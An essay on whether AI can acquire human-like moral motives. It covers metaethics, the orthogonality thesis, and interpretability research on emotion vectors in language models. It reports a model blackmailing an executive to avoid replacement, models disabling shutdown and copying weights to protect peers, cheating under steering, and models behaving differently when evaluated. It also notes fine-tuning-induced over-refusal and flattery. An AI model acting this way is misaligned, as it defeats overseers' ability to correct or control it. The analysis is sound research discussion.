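The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a superior bee would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered in his second edition that many human societies had used female infanticide for this purpose, so he doubted that the bees would be milder. Neither could settle the matter. Sidgwick assumed that a bee clever enough to reflect on her instincts would come to see that killing was wrong, while Darwin expected her to reflect with the feelings she already had. The passage also leaves open whether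 the bees would be mistaken. We cannot infer from it what to expect of a machine with no social instincts, since Darwin derived the bees' conscience from theirs.

### Evolution and moral knowledge

The philosopher Sharon Street used a related point to argue against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks of them. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value. If this influence had nothing to do with the moral facts, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values were correct. A realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive those facts, but there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they should look after their children left more descendants, which would explain why people feel this way whether or not they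 are right.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate evolutionary debunking arguments with an example inspired by Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolution may likewise have given us moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true. If so, an AI that copied human values would copy any errors in them. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that turns out to be, would not completely avoid the problem, because that decision would rest on a value judgment that evolution may also have distorted.

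Street's own solution was constructivism, on which moral facts depend on what would survive careful reflection on the values people actually have. Different evolution would have produced different values and so different moral facts. On this view humans can know what is right, but the bees might be right as well, given what they value. Nor could anyone expect an engineered mind with alien values to reason its way to human ones. Dale and Saad add that constructivism does not protect every belief from debunking. Someone may be certain that wasting food is always wrong, yet that belief might not survive reflection once people understood how they had evolved to hold it.

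They also worry about what an AI would do when it encountered these arguments. Its makers could try to remove the arguments from its training data, but the premises are scattered across so much writing that they would probably miss some. Training it to accept only good debunking arguments could also go wrong. An AI that learned to distrust favouritism towards one's own species as a product of tribal instincts might also reject people's special concern for their friends and families. An AI might also conceal a change in its values until after its release, much as a child in a strict religious home may avoid pursuing doubts until she has left.

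These dangers arise only if the AI holds its values as beliefs about what is right. People who learn that their taste for sugar evolved when food was scarce do not stop liking cake. Similarly, a machine that simply wanted to make paperclips could learn how it came to want this without finding a reason to stop. A debunking argument is more likely to change a mind that is trying to do what is right, which is the kind of mind Yudkowsky wanted to build in 1998.

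### The mailing-list debate of 1998 and 1999

In 1996 Bostrom feared that intelligent minds might converge on values hostile to humans. In 1998 Yudkowsky, then 19, put his hopes in convergence. On 12 September, Yudkowsky (1998) defended a rule he called the Prime Directive of AI, which was never to let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the machine. The novelist Damien Broderick had asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule might be unachievable. He restated it more bluntly, saying that programmers should check all the reasoning about goals, make sure the AI knew it was fallible, and otherwise let it make up its own mind.

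Michael Lorrey proposed telling an AI to pursue its own long-term rational interest, since it would then discover that harming others does not serve that interest. Yudkowsky replied on 14 September that this was exactly wrong. He considered a goal a coercion if the AI could not have thought of it using pure logic alone.

That raises the question of how pure logic could produce a goal in a mind that has none. Yudkowsky gave his answer in early December. Let p be the probability that anything has real value, and V(a) the value of an action a if something does. If nothing has value, the action is worth 0, so its expected value is

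pV(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = pV(a)

As long as the probability p that something matters is above zero, its size doesn't affect which action is best, so the AI can act as if something matters without knowing what. A superintelligence could probably find out, and Yudkowsky could not see what it would do other than what was right, so he concluded that creating one had positive value.

The calculation makes the choice independent of p, but it doesn't determine V(a). If a superintelligence might do great harm, creating one could be the worst action available, and he ruled this out only by assuming that it would do right. The argument also works only for an agent that already prefers actions with a higher expected value. Hume would have called that preference a passion, and a mind without it could accept every step of the argument and still not act on it.

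Yudkowsky also assumed that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's opinion and that nobody yet knew them. Another subscriber, Hal Finney, observed that there are infinitely many ways to rank actions and asked what could single one out as correct. Yudkowsky answered on 4 December that he did not know whether objective morality existed, but hoped it did. Bostrom rejected the assumption that nobody knew any of these answers. In a later message, Bostrom (1998) explained that he was not claiming that ethics had objective truths. But if it did, he thought people could be fairly confident of at least one, that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun.

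They disagreed mainly about motivation. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 6 December, Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He agreed that a superintelligence should be able to recognize good and bad, but thought this did not settle whether it would act on that knowledge. He therefore wanted its makers to give it strong moral drives and a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

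Yudkowsky answered that this was the wrong approach because the makers might get the system wrong. If they defined "human" too rigidly, people might be forced to live forever and forbidden to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers instead of one with particular answers built in. He thought it would be immoral to make sure that it was kind to humans. Bostrom replied the next day that safeguards could reduce the risk, such as a clause that allowed humans or their descendants to overrule other laws by democratic decision. He would put a premium on human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive".

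Yudkowsky was less confident than this suggests. In another message of 7 December, he recalled once predicting that the "Powers", his name for vastly superhuman minds, would be ethical. He had been happy with that prediction until he admitted to himself that he had no idea what "ethical" meant.

Other subscribers doubted that built-in values would work or last. Billy Brown, whom Hanson (1998) quoted on 9 December, thought that any fixed morality module would eventually break, and that programmers could do no better than teach the AI to deduce its own rules. In February, Brown described an AI that starts with the rule that harming humans is wrong. It extends the rule to all living things, decides that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person, and blows up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought the AI's makers could avoid such accidents by giving it a desire to interpret its values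 as they had intended. When Brown predicted that the AI would eventually decide to amend its fundamental values, Bostrom asked what criteria it would use to decide that they needed changing.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, 25 February 1999, that an AI did not need initial goals. He thought its choices would follow from its knowledge and change as it grew more intelligent. He regarded human emotions as the remains of an older mind, with their own way of forming opinions and desires, and thought a designer could leave them out. Bostrom agreed that an AI could do without emotions but thought it still needed goals. He wrote that a military commander may feel nothing and still fight intelligently, but has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

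Yudkowsky and Bostrom then argued about whether anyone changes fundamental values by reasoning. Yudkowsky gave religious conversion as an example, and said that his own values had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about the Singularity (the creation of superhuman intelligence), and finally to doing what is right. Bostrom answered on 1 March that such values can change, as they do at puberty, but that reasoning doesn't cause that change. He added that "do what is right" had almost no content. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that he would give up the Singularity if he thought it was wrong, so he must care more about doing right. He also gave the example of a New Age believer who becomes an agnostic. Bostrom replied that believing in healing crystals is a factual mistake, so giving it up is not a change of values.

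Bostrom had the stronger argument about initial goals. "Do what is right" is itself a goal, and an AI without it would have no more reason to look for moral truth than to count grains of sand. Brown (1998), defending Yudkowsky's design, had already guessed that its programmers would need to give it a fair number of assumptions to get it started. But Yudkowsky was right to worry about mistakes. Bostrom's answer to Brown depended on the AI wanting to interpret its values as its makers meant them, and its makers could get that desire wrong too.

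Yudkowsky soon changed his mind. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which he published in 2001, describes the design features an AI would need in order to be benevolent and analyses how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. He came to think he had made a serious mistake in expecting a superintelligence to discover objective morality and follow it.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of the view that intelligence and motives are separate, known as the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent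 mind that strongly wants to be unintelligent and so may not remain intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view well but doesn't depend on it. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains unless they will fall on a Tuesday. On a Monday, he would choose agony the next day over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man may still plan very well for the life he wants. Similarly, Bostrom argues, even if there were moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever is needed to understand them. So Caplan was wrong to assume in 2016 that the thesis was roughly the same claim as the denial of moral internalism.

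The *Orthogonality Thesis* entry on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any goal people could work out how to pursue, some possible intelligent agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning just as well.

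An agent that wants paperclips would also refuse to become kind, since a kind agent would make fewer of them. Arbital compares it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people because he does not want people to be murdered. This explains why a mind might keep a goal it already has and can protect, but it doesn't show that training would produce a stable goal in the first place.

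Critics object that the same argument would support the possibility of a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind is imaginable, but it would keep making mistakes. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* argues that to take over the world, an AI would have to know calculus and know that there cannot be married bachelors, neither of which it could see or touch. The paper concludes that an AI able to find these truths could find moral truths as well.

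A mind can know a truth and not care about it. Someone who learns that 91 is not a prime number does not start to dislike having 91 books. A moral realist who expects reasoning alone to give a mind moral motives must also assume that moral truths, unlike truths about primes, move everyone who understands them. Arbital calls this "universalist moral internalism". It is stronger than ordinary internalism, which only concerns people who sincerely judge that something is right. A realist can defend the assumption by insisting that a machine that makes paperclips has not truly understood morality, even if it predicts every moral judgment people make, but the machine would still go on making paperclips.

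In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, J. Storrs Hall argues from history that people have become better because they have become smarter, and that AIs will become better still. But people who learned more about foreigners or slaves already had some sympathy that this knowledge could extend to them. Their history therefore cannot show what knowledge would do to a mind with no sympathy. Intelligence also does not seem to have reliably made individuals better. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* cites examples of highly intelligent people whose intelligence seems not to have affected their ethics much.

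None of this makes hostile AI likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people start from the claim that a clever machine could have any goal and wrongly conclude that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated in practice. Bostrom's thesis is about which machines are possible, and the ones people build may be a very unrepresentative sample of those. *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a claim closer to practice, that if humans can build an AI of human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Those goals could include kindness as well as making paperclips.

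The strong form is also less secure than the weak one. In comments on the Arbital entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called 99% confidence in it far too high. He took seriously the possibility that powerful minds could keep only some kinds of goals stable, perhaps those about their own sense data. If orthogonality failed, he thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be the goal an AI could not pursue efficiently. In that case, the failure would count against the hope that intelligence would make machines kind.

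### Which views make human instincts dispensable

Two questions separate the metaethical views: whether a mind without human instincts could know what is right, and whether the knowledge would move it.

| View | Could it know what is right? | Would this alone move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's rationalism | Yes, if it has the kind of reason that Kant thought makes people responsible | Yes |
| Realism with universalist internalism | Yes, if it can fully understand moral facts | Yes |
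| Realism without internalism | Possibly | No, it would also have to want to do right |
| Street's constructivism | It could work out what follows from its own values, and also what follows from human ones | Only its own values would move it |
| Hume's view | It could learn what people approve and disapprove of | No |

Reasoning could replace the instincts entirely only if Kant's view or universalist internalism were correct. Even then, an engineer would have to know that the machine had the right kind of reason or understanding, and skill at planning would not prove that.

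If moral realism is true but internalism is false, a machine would not need human instincts, but it would still need a motive to act morally. A designed desire to do what is right would be enough, though its makers would have to trust the machine to find out what is right. Hume's view also allows a substitute for human instincts, since it requires a passion but not one that evolved in a primate. Makers who accepted Street's constructivism and wanted the machine to do what humans regard as right would have to give it either values close enough to human ones for reflection to lead to similar conclusions, or a desire to act on human values instead of its own. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought that a superintelligence might surpass humans at moral thinking and that its designers would still have to choose its original motives.

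## What training on human text and selection among agents pass on

Developers choose some of an AI's original motives, as Bostrom expected. But a language model also learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody decides in advance everything it will pick up. Developers then select among models, releasing some and abandoning others. Either process might give an AI something like a social instinct that nobody designed.

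### How a language model comes to act like a person

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, its developer feeds it stories, news, conversations and forum posts as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the network gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. The error is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text.

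Nothing in this procedure rewards kindness, but predicting what people will write takes a lot of information about them. Suppose a woman in a story finds out that her brother has sold their mother's ring. A network that represents how angry she is will better predict what she says to him. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, think this is probably why language models come to represent emotions.

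After pretraining, the network can continue almost any text, including a murderer's diary. Post-training then teaches it to write as one character, a helpful assistant. Developers usually collect ratings of sample replies and adjust the network to produce more of the kind that raters like. They can't do this for every situation the assistant will meet, so elsewhere the network relies on what it learned about people and fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, compare the network to an author writing a character in a novel. A novelist can write a jealous husband without being jealous. But unlike the husband, the assistant can harm real people, for example through the emails it sends, so its behavior matters whether or not anything in the network resembles jealousy.

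A model trained on human text could copy people's behaviour, their concepts or their motives. A model that copies only behaviour writes "I'm so sorry" after news of a death because people write that. A model that copies the concept has an internal state that represents grief, which becomes active even when nobody mentions sadness and affects what the model writes next. If a model copied the motive, someone's distress would make it try to help by whatever means it had, including in situations unlike any it had read about. A mind can have the concept without the motive, as psychopaths seem to.

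### Grudges and turn-taking

One way to compare models with people is to have them play games with payoffs. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models from around 2023 play two-player games of ten rounds each (*Playing repeated games with large language models*, 2025). In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

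The best of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4, began by cooperating, but when a program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The researchers changed the order and names of the options, added cover stories and replaced points with dollars, but GPT-4 still rarely resumed cooperating after a defection.

The payoffs may explain what looks like a grudge. The program went on cooperating, so GPT-4 earned 10 points a round by defecting and would have earned 8 by forgiving. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned the most points. But other results don't fit a player trying to maximize its points. GPT-4 did not play differently in the last round, or when the chance of another round varied, whereas people often cooperate more when they expect to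 meet again. It also started cooperating again when the researchers mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. That gives a selfish player in a ten-round game no good reason to stop defecting, but in earlier experiments it had made people more forgiving too.

GPT-4 did worse in a game where a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they go to different events, neither gets any. People often settle into taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated, it kept choosing its own preferred event, so the two ended up at different events half the time. When researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards, but it began to alternate only when they told it to predict first and then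 choose. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with this version coordinated more often than those who played with the original, and were more likely to think they were playing with a human.

More recently, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite fault in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, finding that models cooperate excessively in economic games and respond little to incentives. They then trained models further on the choices that one of two imaginary agents would make. One agent cares only about its own payoff, and the other also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it did, which is close to Kant's test. *LLMs as Machini Moralis*, which describes the same two agents, reports that small datasets were enough to move models towards either. It is hard to imagine a short list of examples making a generous person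 selfish, though the comparison is a little unfair because training changes the network directly, more like a drug than an argument. Still, if a model's cooperation is this easy to change, it depends heavily on whoever trained the model last.

### Scruples in moral dilemmas

Language models can reproduce human moral reactions without having what seems to cause them in people. *A moral Turing test* found that two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, repeated the human pattern of accepting impersonal harm more readily than personal harm. In people, this pattern may come partly from the aversion to violent actions that Cushman and colleagues measured. GPT-3.5 has no body and has never physically hurt anyone, so it presumably gives such answers because people who write about these cases do.

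In a larger comparison, models gave more altruistic answers than people to problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes the experiments, in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave four models and 285 people 9 of these problems and 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle at work.

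In the figures reported by 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models' extra altruism came entirely from questions where being generous required no change, so it may not reflect stronger sympathy. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant doing something. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps a lot of people.

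In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction much more strongly than people did, and they also tended to say no whatever the question was. The study tested this with everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum, asking about a choice and then about its opposite. Between the two wordings, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. Someone who objects to abandoning a friend would object in either wording, so a model that answers no to both "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" has no steady objection to leaving.

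The last experiment compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The ordinary chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The version that had only been pretrained did not, and neither did one that researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The experiment covered only one family of models, but it suggests that the models' least human habits came from the attempt to make them well behaved rather than from imitating people.

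These comparisons may also depend on small details of presentation. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgments are untenable. A single set of answers to trolley problems is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has scruples.

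### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues studied the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, not just its answers. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result for each emotion was a direction in the network's activity, which they call an emotion vector. They could then measure how active the "angry" vector, for example, was when the model processed any other text, and steer the model by adding or subtracting some of the vector as it wrote.

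The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, the vectors' activity changed with the danger. The "loving" vector was active on all twelve test messages, including one from a user facing eviction and one from a user whose dog had died that morning. When somebody asked for help getting more money out of young, low-income players of a game of chance, the "angry" vector was active during the model's reasoning about the harm this would do. Claude therefore has at least the concepts that go with sympathy and indignation.

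The vectors also affect what the model chooses. The researchers offered it pairs of activities from a list of 64 and scored each activity from its wins and losses, the way chess players are rated. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, compared with 1374 for putting data into tables and 583 for helping to defraud old people of their savings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303.

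In a test of blackmail, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant that learned the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, while adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced it to zero. Strong steering toward anger made the assistant tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing nervousness made blackmail more common, and the model expressed few of the moral reservations it usually voiced even when it blackmailed him. This resembles Byrnes's guess about psychopaths, that people who are hard to agitate will have few scruples. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a model's apparent scruples can depend on something like anxiety.

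These experiments also indicate where the model got its emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with the version that had only been pretrained. The two models' emotion readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. The models also preferred much the same activities, except that the finished one liked harmful and unsafe ones less. Human text seems to have supplied the emotion concepts, and post-training seems to have added some of the dislike of doing harm.

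The model's emotion vectors differ greatly from human emotions. The model uses the same vectors for its own character, for the user and for people in stories. They mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that emotions in animals reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Claude's vectors change its output without doing this. It also finds the vectors suspiciously uniform, because the neural signature of a human emotion varies.

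*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the "desperate" vector may partly represent a kind of situation rather than the emotion, because characters in stories are usually desperate when time is short and they have run out of choices. If so, adding the vector makes the model write as if the character were cornered, which leads to desperate acts. Sofroniew and colleagues admit that details of the stories' settings may have affected their vectors. On either interpretation, the vector probably comes from human text. But if the objection is right, monitoring a model's emotions for signs of trouble would miss any part of the situation that no emotion word describes.

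Models seem to reproduce human partiality and punishment as well as sympathy. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that when language models can give something up to enforce fairness between others, they put emotion ahead of what they would lose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested would act to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. The methods included making deliberate errors, disabling shutdown and copying the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a network) elsewhere. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggest that the models may have learned this from people's attachment to loved ones or sympathy for strangers. It could also be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters a great deal to humans, because an aversion to harming any agent would protect them too,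 while solidarity among AIs would leave them out of the models' moral circle.

### Whether training would tend to produce kindness

An AI might also learn to be kind without copying people. Some people hope that many kinds of training will make an AI kind, as long as it has to get on with other agents and its makers reward it for doing so. Human evolution offers some support for this hope. Selection has not turned everyone into a psychopath, because people are fairly good at spotting cheats and avoid partners who don't really care about them. An AI that learned to care about others for similar reasons might not share human tastes in art or humour, but it would still respect what others wanted.

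The AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes this hope in *Niceness is unnatural* and gives four reasons for rejecting it. The first is that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children, but an AI that needs allies can get them in other ways, such as building a record of honesty, letting others inspect its thinking or merging with them completely. None of these requires it to care about anyone.

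Soares also thinks that human kindness has many details that could easily have been different. People are patient up to a point, notice some kinds of cheating more than others, and take on some of a friend's aims but not all of them. A mind that differed on enough of these points might not be kind in any sense we would recognize. People know to watch for the effects of power because it tends to corrupt them, but an AI might be corrupted by something else that nobody would be watching for.

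He also finds it plausible that people understand others with the same brain machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone's pain is itself a little painful. If an AI represented people in one format and itself in another, the rewards that teach a child empathy might teach the AI something else.

Finally, Soares expects an AI's kindness to change when it reflects on itself. He imagines an AI that is kind to particular people but recommends ruthless strategies when it thinks about game theory. If it notices the conflict, it may choose the ruthless strategies and remove its kindness. Or it may notice that it is kind only to people in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by caring about nobody.

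Language models weaken two of these arguments. A model that learns from human text doesn't have to rediscover the details of kindness, because people have described them at length. Claude's emotion vectors are also the same for its own character and for the user, which is close to the overlap Soares thought an AI would be unlikely to have. But that overlap is not empathy, because, as Byrnes objected to Millidge, a network might represent everybody's pain alike and still respond only to its own.

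Soares's point that an agent can win trust without being kind applies to post-training, because a model can earn good ratings by sounding kind. His argument about reflection is harder to test, and one of his own examples shows that reflection can also make someone kinder. In it, a person who enjoys sneering at outsiders has a slight doubt about it and gives it up after thinking it over. An AI that wanted people to do well for their own sake would also have a reason to protect that desire, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Soares's worry is most serious for an AI whose kindness is only a habit that training rewarded.

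Developers can reply that they can steer training towards kindness, and the results of Lu and colleagues partly support them. But more kindness is not always better. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "loving" vector, Claude encouraged a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters, telling him he had a gift. Subtracting some of the vector made Claude blunter, and reducing it generally made responses harsher. A good friend would have told him warmly that he was mistaken, but no single adjustment of the vector produced that response.

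### Competition between AIs

The other route, selection among agents, does not depend on human text. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that AIs are already evolving and that competition will make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) summarizes this argument and the reply he published with fellow philosopher Simon Friederich.

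Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, pass on their traits, and survive or reproduce at different rates because of those traits. AI models differ from one another, new versions inherit much from old ones, and companies drop the models that do badly. Hendrycks expects corporations and governments to hand more and more decisions to whichever AIs help them beat their rivals, and he thinks those AIs will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality.

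Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies and usually exclude those that attack people, so most dogs are friendly. Only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to produce selfish animals. In biology, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. In 2025, Boudry thought AIs were still domesticated by this standard, because people decided which ones to develop and release.

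Boudry doesn't think competition between companies changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers won't put up with crashes. Governments want powerful weapons, but not ones that turn on their owners. But he allows that domestication has limits. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle and pigs still struggle when someone tries to kill them.

He also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who holds that AI did not need to evolve a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. This is less reassuring for language models than for a chess program, because language models learned from the writing of humans, who did evolve and are something like their wild ancestor. In the blackmail test, the steered model wrote "It's my only chance to survive."

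The comparison with dogs is also weak because people can select only for what they can observe. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on the whole animal. Passengers can see a plane crash, but customers and developers mostly see what a model writes. In one of Anthropic's tests, adding desperation made Claude cheat more often on a programming task, without leaving any sign of emotion in its reasoning. Customers may also prefer a model with a fault, such as a tendency to flatter them. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model after widespread complaints that it flattered people too much, but a model that flattered more skilfully might have stayed on sale.

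On balance, Boudry and Friederich have the better argument as long as people control which models survive. Selection by people will favour whatever pleases them, which is closer to the human desire for approval than to sympathy. It will not reliably remove motives they can't see.

Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that AIs competing in a truly Darwinian environment could be dangerous. His example is Robotic Park, a scheme imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build copies of themselves. An AI that copied itself to other computers without permission would be a step toward such an environment, because its makers would no longer decide how many copies existed.

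Hamilton's rule suggests that such a contest would favour an AI that sacrificed itself whenever its copies gained more than it lost, because exact copies have a relatedness of 1. Humans would be unrelated to it, so selection would favour sparing them only while they could retaliate. Such AIs could be devoted to one another and quick to avenge an injury, yet have no sympathy for people. Imitation would be more likely to pass on concern for people, along with the human tendencies to panic, take revenge and favour one's own side.

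### How to tell a copied motive from copied behaviour

A model that has a motive should act on it however the choice is worded. If a model refuses to betray a user when the options are "Case 1" and "Case 2" but not when they are "(A)" and "(B)", the refusal is probably a pattern in text rather than a motive. A model with a motive should also find new means when someone blocks the usual ones. Models protected other models in several quite different ways, so in that respect this behavior looks more like a motive than most answers to moral dilemmas do.

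Changing the payoff of an act is a less conclusive test, because a model that keeps cooperating when defection has a higher payoff might have a scruple or might just be ignoring the payoffs. Combining the two tests would help. A real scruple against cheating should hold when the reward for cheating rises and when the form of the question changes, but it should no longer apply when the act isn't cheating, for example because the other player has agreed to it.

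Tests of behaviour work only if the model acts as it would outside the test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail test because the final version was so aware of being evaluated that it never blackmailed anyone. They also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may teach it to hide them. A developer who removes every alarming sentence from a model's replies may therefore know less about its motives than before.

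Steering avoids some of these problems because it changes a possible cause of the model's behavior, not just the question. To test for sympathy, researchers could find the network's representation of a user's distress, suppress it, and see whether the model stops helping across many different situations, particularly where helping requires a sacrifice and nobody has asked for help. They would need to check that the model still understood that the user was in trouble, since a model that missed this would also stop helping. They would also need to rule out the possibility that the vectors represent situations, perhaps by using cases in which the same distress has very different causes.

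The steering experiments with Claude show that concepts learned from human text can change what a model does. They are better evidence for something like desperation than for lasting concern about other people. Even a model that passed the test for sympathy might be helping to play a sympathetic character well, and it could stop if a user got it to play a different character.

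## Building human-like social drives into a machine

A model's makers could try to give it a social drive on purpose, instead of hoping that it picks up sympathy from human writing. The usual method would be reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and comes to favour actions that have brought more reward. Programmers write the rule that sets the reward. If the rule rewarded the machine when people were happy, much as Byrnes thinks the brain rewards people when their friends are happy, the machine might come to want people to be happy.

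### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He wanted the machine's "primary, innate emotion" to be unconditional love for all humans. He rejected Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because he thought laws are always ambiguous, and he did not want a superintelligent machine looking for loopholes in them.

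In his plan, simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire this recognizer into a far more intelligent machine as its source of reward. The intelligent machine would also learn to predict how happy people would be later, and the prediction would count as a reward too.

Hibbard saw that a machine built to maximize average happiness could have a reason to let an unhappy person die. If three people's happiness is 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, the average is 6, and it rises to 8 if the third person dies. Hibbard instead modeled the machine's motives on a mother's love for her children, since she values each child and gives most of her energy to whichever one needs it. He left out her wish to be with them, because a machine that wanted company might force itself on people who preferred to be alone. He also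 thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own, because people would not understand its thoughts well enough to know what it did when those interests conflicted with theirs.

Hibbard wanted the same drive in uploads. He expected most people eventually to want the long life and greater intelligence of a machine brain, but thought humans too selfish and xenophobic to be trusted with either unless the new brain had love for everyone wired in. He admitted that people would not be themselves without their selfish and negative emotions, but he thought constant reinforcement would make them unlearn those emotions. Anyone who accepted such a brain would therefore be agreeing to stop hating their enemies.

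In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins could satisfy a machine that valued the outward signs of happiness. The machine would appear to work until it could make the mannequins. By 2006, the example had changed to microscopic smiley faces covering the galaxy.

This objection has two parts. The first is that the recognizer might learn the wrong thing. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) tells a story, possibly untrue, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted new photographs from the same collection perfectly but failed when the army tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize clouds.

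A small case shows why examples alone can't rule this out. A black-and-white picture two pixels square can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to divide those forms into smiles and everything else. If a teacher labels 10 of the pictures, the other 6 can still be divided in 2⁶, or 64, ways that fit the labels. For pictures 256 pixels square, the number of possible pictures is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. How the network classifies a picture unlike its examples depends on how it generalizes, and nobody would have thought to include a molecular smiley face among the examples.

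In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) indignantly pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He thought Yudkowsky was imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to make this distinction. On 7 June he added that Yudkowsky had relied on particular examples, such as primitive neural networks, and had not shown a general problem.

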